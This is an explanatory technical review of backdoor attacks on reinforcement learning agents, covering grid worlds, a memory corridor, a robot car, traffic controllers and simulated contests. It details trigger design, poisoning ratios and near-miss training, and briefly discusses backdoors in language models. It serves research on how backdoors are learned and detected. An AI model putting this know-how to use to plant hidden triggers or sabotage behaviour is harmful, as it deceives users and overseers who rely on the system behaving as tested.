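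Distance between inputs is only a rough guide, because learning depends on how similar the output gradients are, and Ashcraft and colleagues did not measure gradients. MiniGrid's object codes are also arbitrary. Lava is 9 and the goal is 8, although the agent must treat them in opposite ways. Farama's *Source code for minigrid.wrappers* documents an alternative format that gives every type, colour and state its own yes-or-no entry. Repeating the experiment in that format would show whether the numbering matters.

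The comparison also changed much more than the trigger:

| | LavaWorld | Randomized LavaWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger present | In every observation of a triggered episode | Only while the cross is in view |
| Hidden behaviour | Enter any lava square | Enter a square of the cross |
| Clean-only stage first | No | Yes |
| Listed training limit | 5 million frames | 50 million frames |
| Training software | torch-ac | RLlib |

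The stricter target is a plausible cause of many failures. In LavaWorld, an agent wandering at random will often enter the river and collect the triggered reward. In Randomized LavaWorld, it must find one of five particular squares, and entering any other lava ends the episode without reward. The curriculum has also taught the agent to avoid lava before triggered episodes begin, so it seldom tries the action that earns the triggered reward. The agent in Parameterized LavaWorld did learn with an equally strict target, but that result comes from a single agent trained for 40 million frames.

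A second difficulty is how long the altered reward lasts. According to Reese and colleagues, once the agent has seen the cross, the altered reward applies until the episode ends, even if the cross leaves the agent's view. An agent that turns away may then receive an observation identical to one from a clean episode, while the goal is worth nothing. An agent without memory can't resolve this overlap. A trained agent can avoid the problem by heading straight for the cross, but an agent that is still exploring will often turn away. LavaWorld has no such overlap because every triggered observation contains the trigger.

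In some runs, triggered and clean observations may have looked alike for another reason. Besides the cross, the researchers tried an "arrow" of three lava squares, and the convergence rates include trigger patterns other than the cross. They could train the agent to react to arrows pointing in any direction or only in particular directions. The agent's view turns with it, so an arrow pointing north looks the same to an agent facing north as an arrow pointing east does to an agent facing east. Unless the surrounding walls reveal the direction, an agent with no sense of direction can't respond to only one of them. Ashcraft and colleagues note that training on particular directions is harder and may require giving the agent a sense of direction.

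An arrow in some direction also appears by chance in about one clean room in four, by the same kind of count as for the cross. If the clean copies kept their normal reward in those rooms, the same pattern was rewarded in opposite ways. The published totals don't separate arrows from crosses, so they don't show how many of the 642 failures arrows account for.

For the cross, accidental near-misses are a weaker explanation. A cross with one square missing turns up in about one clean room in 30. An agent that treated every one of these as the trigger would still pass the 95% threshold on the clean task. (In a different environment, the coloured corridor, the same researchers did find that near-misses caused false activation, and added them to training on purpose.)

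The cross can also appear anywhere in the view, whereas the LavaWorld shift is the same everywhere. In 2020, Karra and colleagues tested how a trigger's position affects image classifiers, training them to read a handwritten 4 as a 5 when a small mark was present. With 20% of the data poisoned and a mark shaped like a reversed lambda, all 45 models were successful when the mark stayed in one place, and 26 of 45 were when its position was random. With another mark, the figures were 43 and 41. A trigger that varies in position can therefore be harder to learn, though how much harder depends on its shape.

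Poor training settings can explain only part of the gap. Settings that made PPO fail should also have spoiled some of the 496 normal runs, unless that task is so easy that almost any settings work. Settings that suit clean data but not the mixture of clean and triggered data are a more likely cause. Reese and colleagues report that each backdoor tended to have its own "sweet spot" for the ratio of the two, and a ratio that suits a shifted observation may not suit a cross. More training alone doesn't seem to close the gap, since the listed training limit for Randomized LavaWorld was ten times higher and its convergence rate was still much lower.

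LavaWorld's trigger is very obvious, yet 46% of backdoor runs failed to learn the hidden behaviour. Ashcraft and colleagues suggest that the modulo operation makes the trigger harder to learn when the values are large. But in the ranges they give for the selected models, the modulo has no effect. The largest possible type code is 10, which becomes at most 210 after adding and 240 after multiplying, and both are below 256. Larger multipliers could give floor and lava the same type code. At 32, for example, an empty square becomes 32 and lava becomes 288, which also wraps round to 32. The wider set of 450 runs may have included such triggers, but the paper doesn't list them.

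The size of the triggered numbers could disrupt training even without wrapping. If the network receives them unscaled, a small change in a weight moves its output far more on a triggered observation than on a clean one. The policy might then suddenly become nearly certain of one action, such as turning on the spot, and stop exploring. Adding a large number also makes the tiles harder to tell apart, because the differences between them become small relative to their values. With 200 added, empty floor is 201 and lava is 209. Training may also have ended too soon, since 5 million frames is an eighth of what the Parameterized LavaWorld agent received.

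The resemblance between triggered and clean observations could therefore explain why results differed between the two environments, but these runs can't isolate its effect. Natural triggers aren't always hard to learn, since nearly every run in the same paper's robot-car environment learned one. A more direct test would keep the rooms, software, curriculum and target of Randomized LavaWorld and change only the signal, by shifting every number in the observation whenever the cross is in view. If most runs then learned to enter the cross, the difficulty would lie in recognising the cross. If they still failed, the stricter target or the lasting reward would be a better explanation.

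## The coloured corridor: patterns that almost match the trigger

In Randomized LavaWorld, clean rooms regularly contain patterns that almost match the trigger. Ashcraft and colleagues also built Colorful Memory, an environment where such patterns hardly ever occur by chance. Their backdoored agents often showed the hidden behaviour in clean episodes there, so the researchers added patterns that almost match the trigger to the training data.

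### An object to remember

Colorful Memory is a version of MiniGrid's Memory task. The agent starts in a small room with a green object, either a ball or a key. It walks down a narrow corridor to a far wall, where a ball lies in one corner and a key in the other. The agent earns a reward for going to the object that matches the one in the room, and nothing for going to the other.

Every wall square takes one of six colours at random in each episode. The colours don't affect the task in a clean episode, but in a triggered one, certain squares show a pattern that the researchers chose before training, and the agent earns its reward by going to the wrong object. The main trigger covers nine squares, seven on the far wall and two at the end of the corridor. Another covers three squares to the agent's left at the start, and some agents had to respond to both together. The agent always sees these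 squares, whereas it could miss the lava cross. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2024) includes a public set of clean and backdoored agents from this environment for developing detectors.

At the end of the corridor, the agent can no longer see the starting room, so episodes that began with a ball look the same as episodes that began with a key, even though they call for opposite choices. This overlap exists even in the clean task, and a policy without memory can only guess. Ashcraft and colleagues therefore used gated recurrent units, network layers that pass a list of numbers from each time step to the next and learn what to keep and what to overwrite.

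The correct turn depends on which object was in the room, which side that object is on now, and whether the trigger is present. Changing any one of these reverses the correct turn, so the network has to combine all three. An agent that ignores the trigger still makes the rewarded choice in about 80% of training episodes. With the three-square trigger, the agent must also retain information about the colours as it moves down the corridor, because they are out of view when it chooses.

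Recurrent networks are harder to train. The researchers found that learning depended on how they set the initial weights, and that letting the gradient flow back through six time steps helped. Training took hundreds of millions of frames, although the task is short. The best agents averaged a reward of 0.97, which corresponds to about eight steps, so six steps cover most of a good agent's episode. An agent that is still wandering may have seen the object more than six steps before it chooses, and then no gradient directly connects its choice to that object.

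### Why clean episodes rarely correct the mistake

False activation was most common when the random wall colours resembled the trigger. Ordinary clean data do little to correct this because they rarely include such walls. Nine squares, each in one of six colours, allow 6⁹ = 10,077,696 patterns. Of these, C(9, k)·5ᵏ differ from the trigger in exactly k squares, since there are C(9, k) ways to choose the squares and five other colours for each. Only 1 + 45 + 900 = 946 patterns differ in two squares or fewer.

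| Squares that differ from the trigger | Patterns | Frequency in clean episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 in 10,077,696 |
| At most 1 | 46 | 1 in 219,080 |
| At most 2 | 946 | 1 in 10,653 |
| At most 3 | 11,446 | 1 in 880 |
| At most 4 | 90,196 | 1 in 112 |
| At most 5 | 483,946 | 1 in 21 |

With eight clean copies, two triggered copies and episodes of equal length, the agent sees about 2,700 triggered episodes for every clean episode whose pattern differs from the trigger in at most two squares. If the network's output gradients are similar for the trigger and these near-misses, each triggered episode also makes the wrong choice more likely on near-misses, and almost no clean episodes counteract this effect.

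An agent with a loose rule for recognising the trigger would also pass the usual tests. If it accepts any pattern that matches at least four of the trigger's nine squares, it chooses wrongly in 4.8% of clean episodes and still meets the 95% threshold that Ashcraft and colleagues use for convergence. If it requires at least six matching squares, it chooses wrongly in one clean episode in 880 and has about an 89% chance of making no mistakes in 100 clean tests.

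Three squares allow only 216 possible patterns, so one clean episode in 14 has a wall that differs from the trigger in a single square. This gives the agent many chances to learn that such walls are harmless. But one clean episode in 216 contains the exact trigger. Unless the researchers filtered these episodes out, the same choice at that wall earned opposite rewards in clean and triggered episodes. Triggered episodes with that wall outnumber clean ones 54 to 1, so a policy that maximises its reward would choose wrongly in both. This lowers clean success by only 0.46%, but a user who ran 1,000 clean tests would encounter the trigger four or five times.

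### Adding near-misses on purpose

To make a close-to-trigger episode, Ashcraft and colleagues copied the trigger pattern, randomly changed a few of its squares to other colours, and put the result where the trigger would go. In these episodes the agent still earned its reward for choosing the matching object. Of the ten parallel copies of the environment, four were clean, four were close-to-trigger and two were triggered. If the researchers changed one or two squares each time, the agent went through two near-misses for every triggered episode, instead of one for every 2,700.

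In these episodes, a network that detects the trigger by adding up matching squares has to make a much sharper distinction. A typical clean wall matches 1.5 of the trigger's nine squares by chance. To separate the outputs for that wall and the trigger by 8, as in the two-weight policy with an obvious trigger, each matching square has to contribute about 1.1. To get the same separation from a clean wall with eight matching squares, each has to contribute 8. Close-to-trigger episodes therefore bring back the problem of opposite rewards for nearly identical observations, which random walls had mostly avoided.

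According to Ashcraft and colleagues, the change reduced false activation and improved the agents' overall performance. They don't report false activation rates before or after the change, or a controlled comparison of agents trained with and without close-to-trigger episodes, so the size of the effect is unknown. The 24 backdoored agents they examined in detail succeeded in 100% of clean and triggered episodes, but the researchers had selected them for that. A perfect score on ordinary clean episodes is also weak evidence of how an agent responds to patterns that almost match the trigger, for the reasons above.

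### Backdoored agents learned the clean task more often

Across all training runs, 90 of 180 normal agents (50.0%) learned the clean task. Of 360 backdoored agents, 310 (86.1%) learned the clean task and 242 (67.2%) learned the hidden behaviour. At least 68 backdoored agents therefore learned only the clean task, a failure that was also common in Randomized LavaWorld. Oddly, backdoored agents learned the clean task more often than normal agents, which had nothing else to learn.

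Ashcraft and colleagues say the reason is unclear but suggest that the backdoored agents may have benefited from additional training. The selected agents' rewards in clean episodes fit this explanation. The backdoored agents averaged 0.97, or about eight steps, while the normal ones averaged 0.91 to 0.93, or about 19 to 25 steps. A normal agent could stop training once it reliably chose the right object, even by a roundabout route, but a backdoored agent had to continue until it had learned both behaviours.

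Additional training is a weaker explanation for the normal runs that never reached 95%. Under the stopping rules the researchers describe, training ended early only for agents that were already succeeding, so the failed runs should have continued to the training limit.

The close-to-trigger episodes may have helped instead. In six of the ten copies, the trigger squares looked almost the same every time, so the backdoored agents faced fewer random colours while they learned to remember the object. The normal agents presumably had random walls throughout. Training normal agents on the same partly fixed walls would test this.

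### Adjusting the mixture during training

Yang and colleagues, whose agent crossed a grid full of holes, also planted their backdoor in a recurrent network. Instead of fixing the mixture, they adjusted it according to performance. Before each episode, they chose the clean environment with probability

0.5 + P_t − P_c,

where P_c and P_t are the agent's latest performance in the clean and triggered environments. If it succeeds 90% of the time in clean episodes and 60% in triggered ones, the next episode is clean with probability 20% and triggered with probability 80%.

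In the two-weight example, a faint trigger ruined training because the clean behaviour got far ahead, which this rule would prevent. The trigger's own effect would also initially grow 2.5 times as fast as with 20% triggered episodes, though still in proportion to e². Yang and colleagues did not compare their rule with a fixed mixture, and they also moved their agents gradually from easy grids to hard ones, so the rule alone may not explain their success. On the kind of grid used for training, a normal and a backdoored agent both had clean success rates of about 94%, within 1.4 percentage points of each other.

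False activation seems to have had a different cause here. Some of the network's internal values shifted when the coloured patch appeared and stayed shifted after it had gone. When the researchers changed such values by hand, the agent switched destination but still avoided the holes, so the values seem to have stored which goal to pursue. On the empty 23-by-23 grid where the agent always went to the attacker's corner, these values left their normal range between steps 23 and 30, although no patch had appeared. The hidden behaviour also switched off partway through a triggered episode.

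Most of these errors occurred in environments quite different from the training ones, so adding patterns that closely resemble the patch to training would probably not have prevented them. Yang and colleagues suggest training on more varied grids, or penalising the agent heavily for unwanted activation. They expect the penalty to make the agent miss some real triggers.

### How widely a learned trigger generalises

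Image classifiers also respond to many patterns besides the one they were trained on. Qiao, Yang and Li (2019), in *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, planted 3 by 3 pixel triggers and searched for other patterns of that size that produced the attacker's label. For one trigger, the working patterns formed a continuous range, and many worked better than the original. A classifier trained on a checkerboard also responded to the inverted checkerboard, which differs from it in all nine pixels. The number of matching squares is therefore only a rough guide to whether a network will respond to a pattern.

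A search like this can mislead because it may exploit weaknesses unrelated to the backdoor. Grosse, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Smoothing*, found patterns that reliably produced a chosen label even in classifiers without a backdoor. But in Qiao and colleagues' experiments, searches for labels other than the attacker's found patterns that worked less than 6% of the time on average, so the backdoor probably accounts for most of the range.

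Grosse and colleagues also measured tolerance without searching for new patterns. They added random noise to each image 250 times and recorded how much the predicted label varied. The label hardly varied when the image contained a well-learned trigger, but varied much more for clean images and for images with a pattern the network had not trained on. Across 17 classifiers of small photographs, the correlation between this variation and the trigger's success rate was −0.77, so the triggers that worked best also tended to tolerate the most noise.

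Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, measured how close an image must come to the trigger to activate a backdoor. They gradually moved a classifier's internal representation of clean photographs towards that of triggered ones. By 60% of the way, the probability of the attacker's label had risen from about 7% to about 90%. But when they altered images to cause any error, the classifier seldom chose the attacker's label. So the range of inputs that activate the backdoor is wide but far from most clean images, much like the near-misses in the corridor. These classifiers learned from labels, however, and a policy that learns from rewards may tolerate more or less deviation from the trigger.

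Evidence from language models is mixed on whether near-matches activate a backdoor. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) found that the trigger "tell me seriously" worked 99.23% of the time, while "seriously" alone worked 20.94% of the time. But Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes backdoors as "fuzzy" and reports that partial or corrupted triggers often activate them. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that different trigger words worked and that a trigger's position in the prompt had little effect.

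The difference may depend on how often clean data contain part of the trigger. People use "seriously" in ordinary sentences, so clean examples can teach a model to ignore it, just as clean episodes can teach an agent to ignore near-misses of the three-square trigger. Microsoft's example is the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, and a cut-off version would almost never appear in ordinary text. None of these studies tested this explanation.

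## The robot car: a natural trigger that is easy to learn

Natural triggers can be easy to learn. In Modified Safety Gymnasium, the fourth environment that Ashcraft and colleagues built, a simulated car drives to a green circle and avoids a red one. The trigger is a pair of ordinary moving blocks that stay at fixed angles around the car, and it makes the car drive to the red circle instead. Across 240 training runs with this backdoor, the car learned the hidden behaviour in 239 and the clean task in all 240.

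### What the car senses

The simulator comes from *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a collection of robot tasks for studying how agents can learn under safety constraints. Ashcraft and colleagues place the car, the two circles and several teal cubes at random. The car has two front wheels with separate motors and a free-rolling rear wheel. At each step the agent sets both motors to continuous values instead of choosing from a short list of actions. Touching the green circle ends the episode with a bonus, and touching the red one ends it with a penalty. The cubes move around and don't affect the reward.

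The car senses its surroundings with a simulated lidar, which measures the direction and distance of objects. In the older Safety Gym, on which this simulator is based, each lidar sensor detects only one kind of object and fills a row of bins with values, as *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (2020) explains. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy* (2022) describes joining these rows and other readings, such as the robot's speed, into one long list of numbers. The car has three rows, one each for the green circle, the red circle and the cubes, so each lidar value's position in the list always corresponds to the same kind of object and the same direction relative to the front of the car.

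### A reward at every step

The car also earns a small reward at every step for moving the right way. In clean episodes this shaping reward is

(d_green − d′_green) − ½·α·(d_red − d′_red), with α = 1 − min(d_red, 1).

Here d is the car's current distance from a circle, and d′ is its distance one step later if it keeps its current velocity. The first part rewards progress towards the green circle. The second part penalises approaching the red circle, but only within a distance of 1, and the penalty grows as the car gets closer.

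Suppose the car is 2 units from the green circle and 0.6 from the red one, and a step brings it 0.02 closer to both. Then α is 0.4, and the reward is 0.02 − ½ × 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.016.

In triggered episodes, the two circles swap places in the formula, as do the bonus and the penalty. The shaping reward doesn't simply change sign, although Ashcraft and colleagues call this inverting the reward. The same step now earns 0.02, because it approaches the red circle while the green one is too far away to matter. The same movement can therefore be right in both clean and triggered episodes. The two rewards directly oppose each other only when the circles lie in opposite directions or when the car is close to one of them.

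### An algorithm built for competing rewards

Ashcraft and colleagues trained the car with OPAC2, an off-policy method that Markowitz, Silverberg and Collins, from the same laboratory, introduced in *Handling Cost and Constraints with Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023). An off-policy method can learn from experience that earlier versions of the policy collected, whereas PPO discards each batch of experience after a few updates. For the car, OPAC2 stored up to a million steps and drew 256 of them at random for each update.

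OPAC2 trains separate networks for the policy, V and Q. For each stored observation, it samples a new action from the current policy, computes the advantage Q − V and makes a policy gradient update. A bonus for varied actions keeps the agent exploring. On Safety Gym tasks, OPAC2 typically performed about as well as PPO while using 20 to 50 times fewer samples.

Markowitz and colleagues designed OPAC2 for rewards that combine incentives and costs, such as reaching a goal while avoiding obstacles. They found that two popular off-policy methods often overweighted one and underweighted the other, because errors in the estimated values affected the two unequally. OPAC2 was much less prone to this, and they suggest that a similar approach may help when one network has to learn several tasks. A backdoored network has to learn both normal and triggered behavior, so OPAC2 may suit the problem unusually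 well.

### Results without selection

To create the trigger, the researchers take control of two cubes and keep each 0.5 units from the car at a fixed angle to its heading. They choose the angles at random for each trigger, with the cubes at least 30° apart. For example, a trigger might have a cube on either side of the car or both cubes behind it.

They then examined 80 models in detail, ten normal and ten backdoored for each of four network sizes. The networks had two or three hidden layers of 181 or 256 units. Unlike the models from the other three environments, these were not selected for their success.

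| | Clean episodes: reached green | Triggered episodes: reached red |
|---|---|---|
| 40 normal models | 99% | 3–4% |
| 40 backdoored models | 98% | 98% |

The backdoored models achieved the same success rates at every network size, although the wider networks have about twice as many weights between hidden layers as the narrower ones. With success rates this high, the comparison can't show whether size would matter for a harder trigger.

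Half of the models trained with only the two cubes that form the trigger, and half trained with four cubes. Ashcraft and colleagues expected four to be harder because the extra cubes might distract the agent. They don't report the two groups separately, but since the overall average is 98%, the groups' averages can differ by at most about five points.

The normal models reached the red circle in 3% to 4% of triggered episodes but failed in only about 1% of clean ones. The cubes therefore seem to affect even an agent without a backdoor, perhaps by getting in its way. Ashcraft and colleagues write that the car can push cubes but slows down when it does, while Reese and colleagues write that the cubes don't obstruct the car.

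### Why this trigger may be easy

Ashcraft and colleagues did not test why so many runs succeeded, so the explanations below are hypotheses.

One reason the trigger is easy to learn is that it looks almost the same at every step. The cubes turn with the car, so they produce nearly constant values at the same positions in the list of lidar readings. Ashcraft and colleagues compare this to writing those values directly into the observation. A single unit in the network's first layer could detect the trigger by adding up a few readings. The lava cross, by contrast, can appear anywhere in the agent's view or leave it. *PNAct* uses a related simulator, and its trigger is the positions of vases in the room. A moving robot's lidar would register such vases at a different angle and distance at every step, so that kind of trigger would be a useful comparison.

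The trigger also uses inputs that the clean task hardly needs. The car can reach the green circle while almost ignoring the cubes, so the network can use the cube readings for the backdoor. In Randomized LavaWorld, by contrast, the trigger consists of lava, which the agent must recognise and avoid in clean episodes. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because the wall colours in Colorful Memory are also irrelevant to the clean task, and about a third of the backdoor runs there failed to learn the hidden behaviour.

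Feedback at every step may matter more. A lava agent earns no reward for the hidden behaviour until it enters the right square, but the car earns some as soon as it turns slightly towards the red circle in a triggered episode, even if it never gets there. The two-weight policy gave up on the hidden behaviour early, and this feedback could keep the car from doing the same.

The shaping reward may also cause less gradient conflict. Suppose a simple policy moves the car in the direction

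u·g + v·h,

where g and h are arrows of length 1 pointing to the green and red circles, and the weights u and v start at zero. If both circles are more than 1 unit away and their directions are unrelated, the average shaping reward is proportional to u in clean episodes and to v in triggered ones. The gradients with respect to (u, v) are then (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles. In the two-weight example, clean and triggered episodes pulled the shared weight in exactly opposite directions.

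This policy can't respond to the trigger, so it describes only the start of training, when the car would learn to approach both circles. Conflict returns near the circles, where the second part of the shaping reward applies, and the final bonus and penalty increase the conflict. Nobody has published measurements of how large these effects are in the trained networks.

The algorithm may also have helped. OPAC2 keeps old experience, so its Q network can still learn the reward for driving to the red circle even after the current policy has stopped driving there.

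### Similar frames and similar sequences

Ashcraft and colleagues wonder whether this trigger is in-distribution. The wandering cubes can end up in the trigger positions by chance, so a single triggered observation, or frame, can occur naturally. But the trigger lasts for the whole episode, and for that to happen by chance, both cubes would have to copy every turn the car makes. The researchers say such a series of observations would almost certainly be out-of-distribution.

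They reply that they would call the sequence in-distribution if it has any chance of occurring. They are less sure about sequences with zero probability, since in principle such events can still occur. They also point out that their networks have no memory and receive one frame at a time, so only the individual frames matter for these agents.

The argument about probability needs a tolerance to be useful. When positions vary continuously, any exact sequence has a probability of zero, including the sequence in an ordinary clean episode. The argument should instead use the chance that the cubes stay within, say, 5° of the trigger angles for 50 steps.

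As a made-up example, suppose the lidar divides the circle into 16 sectors and each of two cubes is equally likely to be in any of them. The cubes would then occupy the trigger's two sectors in one of every 128 frames. If each cube also has a one-in-ten chance of being at about the right distance, one in 12,800 clean frames would match the trigger. Over thousands of clean episodes, many frames would match, but the match might never last for a whole episode.

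Triggered and clean observations can therefore look alike as single frames, if their numbers are close, or as sequences, if those numbers stay close over time. A triggered frame is close to an ordinary one because it differs only in the positions of two cubes, which also vary in clean episodes. A triggered sequence is very unusual, and someone watching the car might well notice two cubes following it.

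Which kind of overlap matters depends on whether the agent has memory. The car's policy has none, so it can't tell that the cubes have been following it and has to recognise the trigger from each frame separately. When a clean frame matches the trigger by chance, the car will steer towards the red circle for a moment. This probably does little harm, because the cubes soon move on and the car can turn back. The same overlap would do more harm in a lava room, where one wrong step ends the episode.

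The three-square trigger in Colorful Memory is the opposite case, because the frame in which the agent chooses an object may be identical in clean and triggered episodes, and only the earlier frames differ.

### The four environments compared

The convergence rates below again use a threshold of 95%.

| | LavaWorld | Randomized LavaWorld | Colorful Memory | Modified Safety Gymnasium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
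| Trigger | Every number shifted or scaled | Pattern of lava squares | Colours of certain wall squares | Two cubes at fixed angles to the car |
| Can occur naturally | No | Yes | Yes | Single frames can; the full sequence is doubtful |
| Trigger in view | At every step | Part of the episode | Part of the episode | At every step |
| Reward | At the end | At the end | At the end | At every step |
| Algorithm | PPO | PPO | PPO | OPAC2 |
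| Network | Convolutional or fully connected | Convolutional or fully connected | Convolutional with memory | Fully connected |
| Listed training limit (frames) | 5 million | 50 million | 4 billion | 10 million |
| Normal runs: learned the clean task | 92.2% | 100% | 50.0% | 100% |
| Backdoor runs: learned the clean task | 93.1% | 83.9% | 86.1% | 100% |
| Backdoor runs: learned the hidden behaviour | 53.8% | 13.4% | 67.2% | 99.6% |

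Natural triggers in the table are not consistently harder to learn than artificial ones. LavaWorld, the only environment whose trigger can't occur naturally, had a lower convergence rate for the hidden behaviour than two environments with natural triggers. This holds even without the car, since Colorful Memory also had a higher rate than LavaWorld with the same algorithm and a reward only at the end. Ashcraft and colleagues conclude only that in-distribution triggers "can" be more challenging to learn, which fits the Randomized LavaWorld result.

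The table can't show why the car did so well. None of the other environments gives a reward at every step, uses OPAC2 or has continuous actions, so any of these could explain the car's high rate. The mix of training data may also differ, since the researchers don't give a ratio of clean to triggered data for the car. As in the lava comparison, the rates also pool runs with different triggers and settings.

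The table also does not measure how closely triggered observations resemble clean ones, which is separate from whether a trigger can occur naturally. Even if it did give a numerical distance, distances between lidar readings would be hard to compare with distances between grid codes.

### An experiment that would isolate resemblance

A controlled test would use one environment and one algorithm, and change only how closely clean observations resemble triggered ones. The car is a good starting point because almost every run succeeds, so any drop in the success rate would be easy to detect.

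The triggered episodes could stay as they are. In the clean episodes, two cubes would also accompany the car, but one would be off its trigger angle by a fixed amount. This offset would be 90°, 45°, 20°, 10° or 5° in different groups of runs, provided that the lidar can register such small differences. The reward, network, mixture of data and length of training would be the same for every group. Because cubes would follow the car in both kinds of episode, the sequences would be similar as well as the frames. A final group would use 0° as a check, since the observations would then overlap completely and every run should fail.

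About 100 runs per group would usually distinguish a convergence rate of 99% from one of 90%, and Ashcraft and colleagues have already trained 240 backdoored cars. If the rate fell steadily as the angle shrank, resemblance alone would be making the backdoor harder to learn. Recording the cosine between clean and triggered gradients would show whether gradient conflict increased too. Repeating the runs with a reward only at the end of each episode would test whether the original trigger is so easy to learn because of feedback at every step.

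## Traffic and contests: triggers made of other agents' ordinary behaviour

The two cubes that trigger the robot car's backdoor follow the car, which ordinary cubes don't do. The movements of other drivers or players are less conspicuous triggers, because a policy that shares a road or a game with them must respond to them anyway. But an attacker who drives another car or plays the other side can't set the observation exactly, since it also depends on what the policy and everyone else do. The policy therefore has to recognise a range of situations as the trigger, and some of them may be close to situations that call for normal behaviour.

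### A car that smooths traffic

Cars on a ring road can jam without any accident, because small differences in speed grow into waves of stopping and starting. A single automated car can damp these waves. In *Stop-and-Go*, Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) planted a backdoor in the controller of such a car. Their main simulation has 21 vehicles on a 230-metre ring. The controller receives the speed and position of its own car and of the car in front, and chooses an acceleration. A normal controller removed the waves within about 50 seconds.

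A trigger is a combination of three numbers: the car's speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them. In the congestion attack, the controller brakes hard at one combination and accelerates at another, which restarts the waves. In the crash attack, it accelerates towards a slower car just ahead, when a normal controller would brake. The crash trigger is centred on a speed of 4.02 metres per second for the controlled car, 1.99 metres per second for the car in front and a gap of 2.36 metres. The researchers restricted triggers to speeds and gaps that real traffic can produce, so they are in-distribution.

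They also wanted triggers close to genuine data, and measured closeness with the Mahalanobis distance:

d(x) = √((x − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − m))

Here m is the average genuine observation and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. A deviation therefore counts as large only if it is large relative to the variation in normal traffic. The researchers report that 99% of genuine data lies within a distance of 26.98, while the congestion trigger is at 15.48 and the crash trigger is at 8.8.

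These figures are probably values of d², not d. Over the data used to compute m and Σ, the average of d² always equals the number of quantities measured, which is three here. At most 1% of observations can then have a d² above 300, or a d above about 17, so the 99% limit on d can't be 26.98. If the figures are squared distances, the crash trigger's distance from the centre is about 1.7 times the root-mean-square distance of genuine observations, and the congestion trigger's is about 2.3 times. Both triggers could then occur in normal traffic, though they wouldn't be typical of it.

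The Mahalanobis distance also measures only how far a trigger is from the centre of the data. Traffic on the ring alternates between waves and smooth flow, so a point between the two could be near the centre but far from every real observation. The distance from each trigger to the nearest clean observations would better indicate how hard the backdoor is to learn.

### One trigger sample for every hundred genuine ones

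To plant the backdoor, Wang, Sarkar and colleagues collected 80,000 genuine observations, each with the acceleration the normal controller chose. They added 800 trigger samples with malicious accelerations and retrained the controller on the mixture. The poisoning rate was about 1%, compared with the 10% to 20% that Ashcraft and Karra often used. The method as described gives the controller the desired acceleration for every sample, so it doesn't have to discover the hidden behaviour by trial and error, which may be why so little poisoned data was enough. However, Yu and Liu (2022), in *Don't Watch Me*, classify the attack as one that uses a special reward.

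The backdoor barely reduced performance in normal traffic. The backdoored controller's average total reward was 468.2, against 469.2 for the normal one, and the largest loss in any experiment was 1%. The crash attack succeeded in all 20 simulations with different starting conditions. In a demonstration of the congestion attack, the car braked at 2.1 metres per second squared where a normal controller would have accelerated gently, and the waves returned about 25 seconds later.

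A crash is easy to cause, though. On a two-lane ring, the researchers trained the car to accelerate at 0.69 metres per second squared when it met the trigger. In the test it accelerated at only 0.09 and still crashed, because it was closing a gap of about two metres at about two metres per second, and failing to brake for one second was enough. They don't report how many training runs failed, or what the controller did at combinations just outside the trigger range. The rewards in normal traffic rule out frequent false activation but not occasional mistakes.

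### Manoeuvres that unfold over time

The *Stop-and-Go* controller can recognise its trigger from a single observation. A trigger can also be a sequence of individually ordinary moves. In *BLAST* (2025), one player's unit moves in a set pattern in a team game such as StarCraft, which makes an agent sabotage its own team. Yu and Liu's trigger was a short series of manoeuvres by a nearby car. They trained a driving policy with memory, using rewards in a single environment, and kept the malicious rewards similar in size to the genuine ones. The attack succeeded more than 98.5% of the time, and normal performance changed by at most 3.1%.

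Sequences can have near-misses too. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained simulated cars on a fixed set of recorded drives, 10% of them poisoned. The attack aimed to make the victim turn sharply left when two other cars passed at the same time. It learned this, but also turned when only one car passed. Chen, Feng and colleagues attributed this to the similarity between the two situations. They used the same remedy as Ashcraft and colleagues in the coloured corridor, adding as many near-miss drives as triggered ones, with normal driving as the correct response.

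Chen and colleagues measured the effect of including near-misses in training, which Ashcraft and colleagues did not. The victim failed to reach its destination in 78% to 100% of near-miss episodes when trained without near-misses, but in only 0% to 13% when trained with them. It then failed no more often than an agent without a backdoor did in ordinary driving on the same maps. Including near-misses did not reduce performance in clean episodes.

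The test was fairly easy. The researchers scored how well each drive matched the trigger and used only those below a cut-off as near-misses, which left out the closest ones. They also tested the victim on the same near-miss scenarios they had used in training. The improvement is large, but it doesn't show how closely a manoeuvre must match the trigger before the victim responds to it.

More complex triggers were harder to learn. On the hardest maps, at the same poisoning rate, two cars passing together made the victim fail every time, while a combination of sudden braking and overtaking made it fail 56% of the time.

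### An opponent that stands still

*BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) uses contests between simulated bodies, either two-legged humanoids or four-legged "ants". In Run to Goal, each player tries to reach its own finish line first. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to get past a blocker. In Sumo, a player has to touch its opponent and still be standing after the opponent falls. The trigger is the opponent standing still for a while, and the hidden behaviour is to lose as quickly as possible.

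The researchers regard standing still as a good compromise between two requirements. The trigger shouldn't be conspicuous, because a strange movement might attract attention, but it can't work as a trigger if it is too similar to what a normal opponent does. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) likewise notes that a defender would have to recognise a subtle pattern over many steps, which is a difficulty for the behavioural defences covered later.

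Their results for triggers of different lengths come closer than any experiment described so far to testing the effect of resemblance between triggered and clean observations. The table gives the backdoored agent's win rate over 1,000 games.

| Contest | No trigger | 5 steps | 10 steps | 30 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (ants) | 49.9% | 40.9% | 31.7% | 16.5% | 17.4% | 5.0% |
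| Run to Goal (humanoids) | 47.1% | 11.2% | 14.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 49.9% | 27.8% | 19.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sumo | 28.1% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 10.0% | 9.1% | 8.7% |

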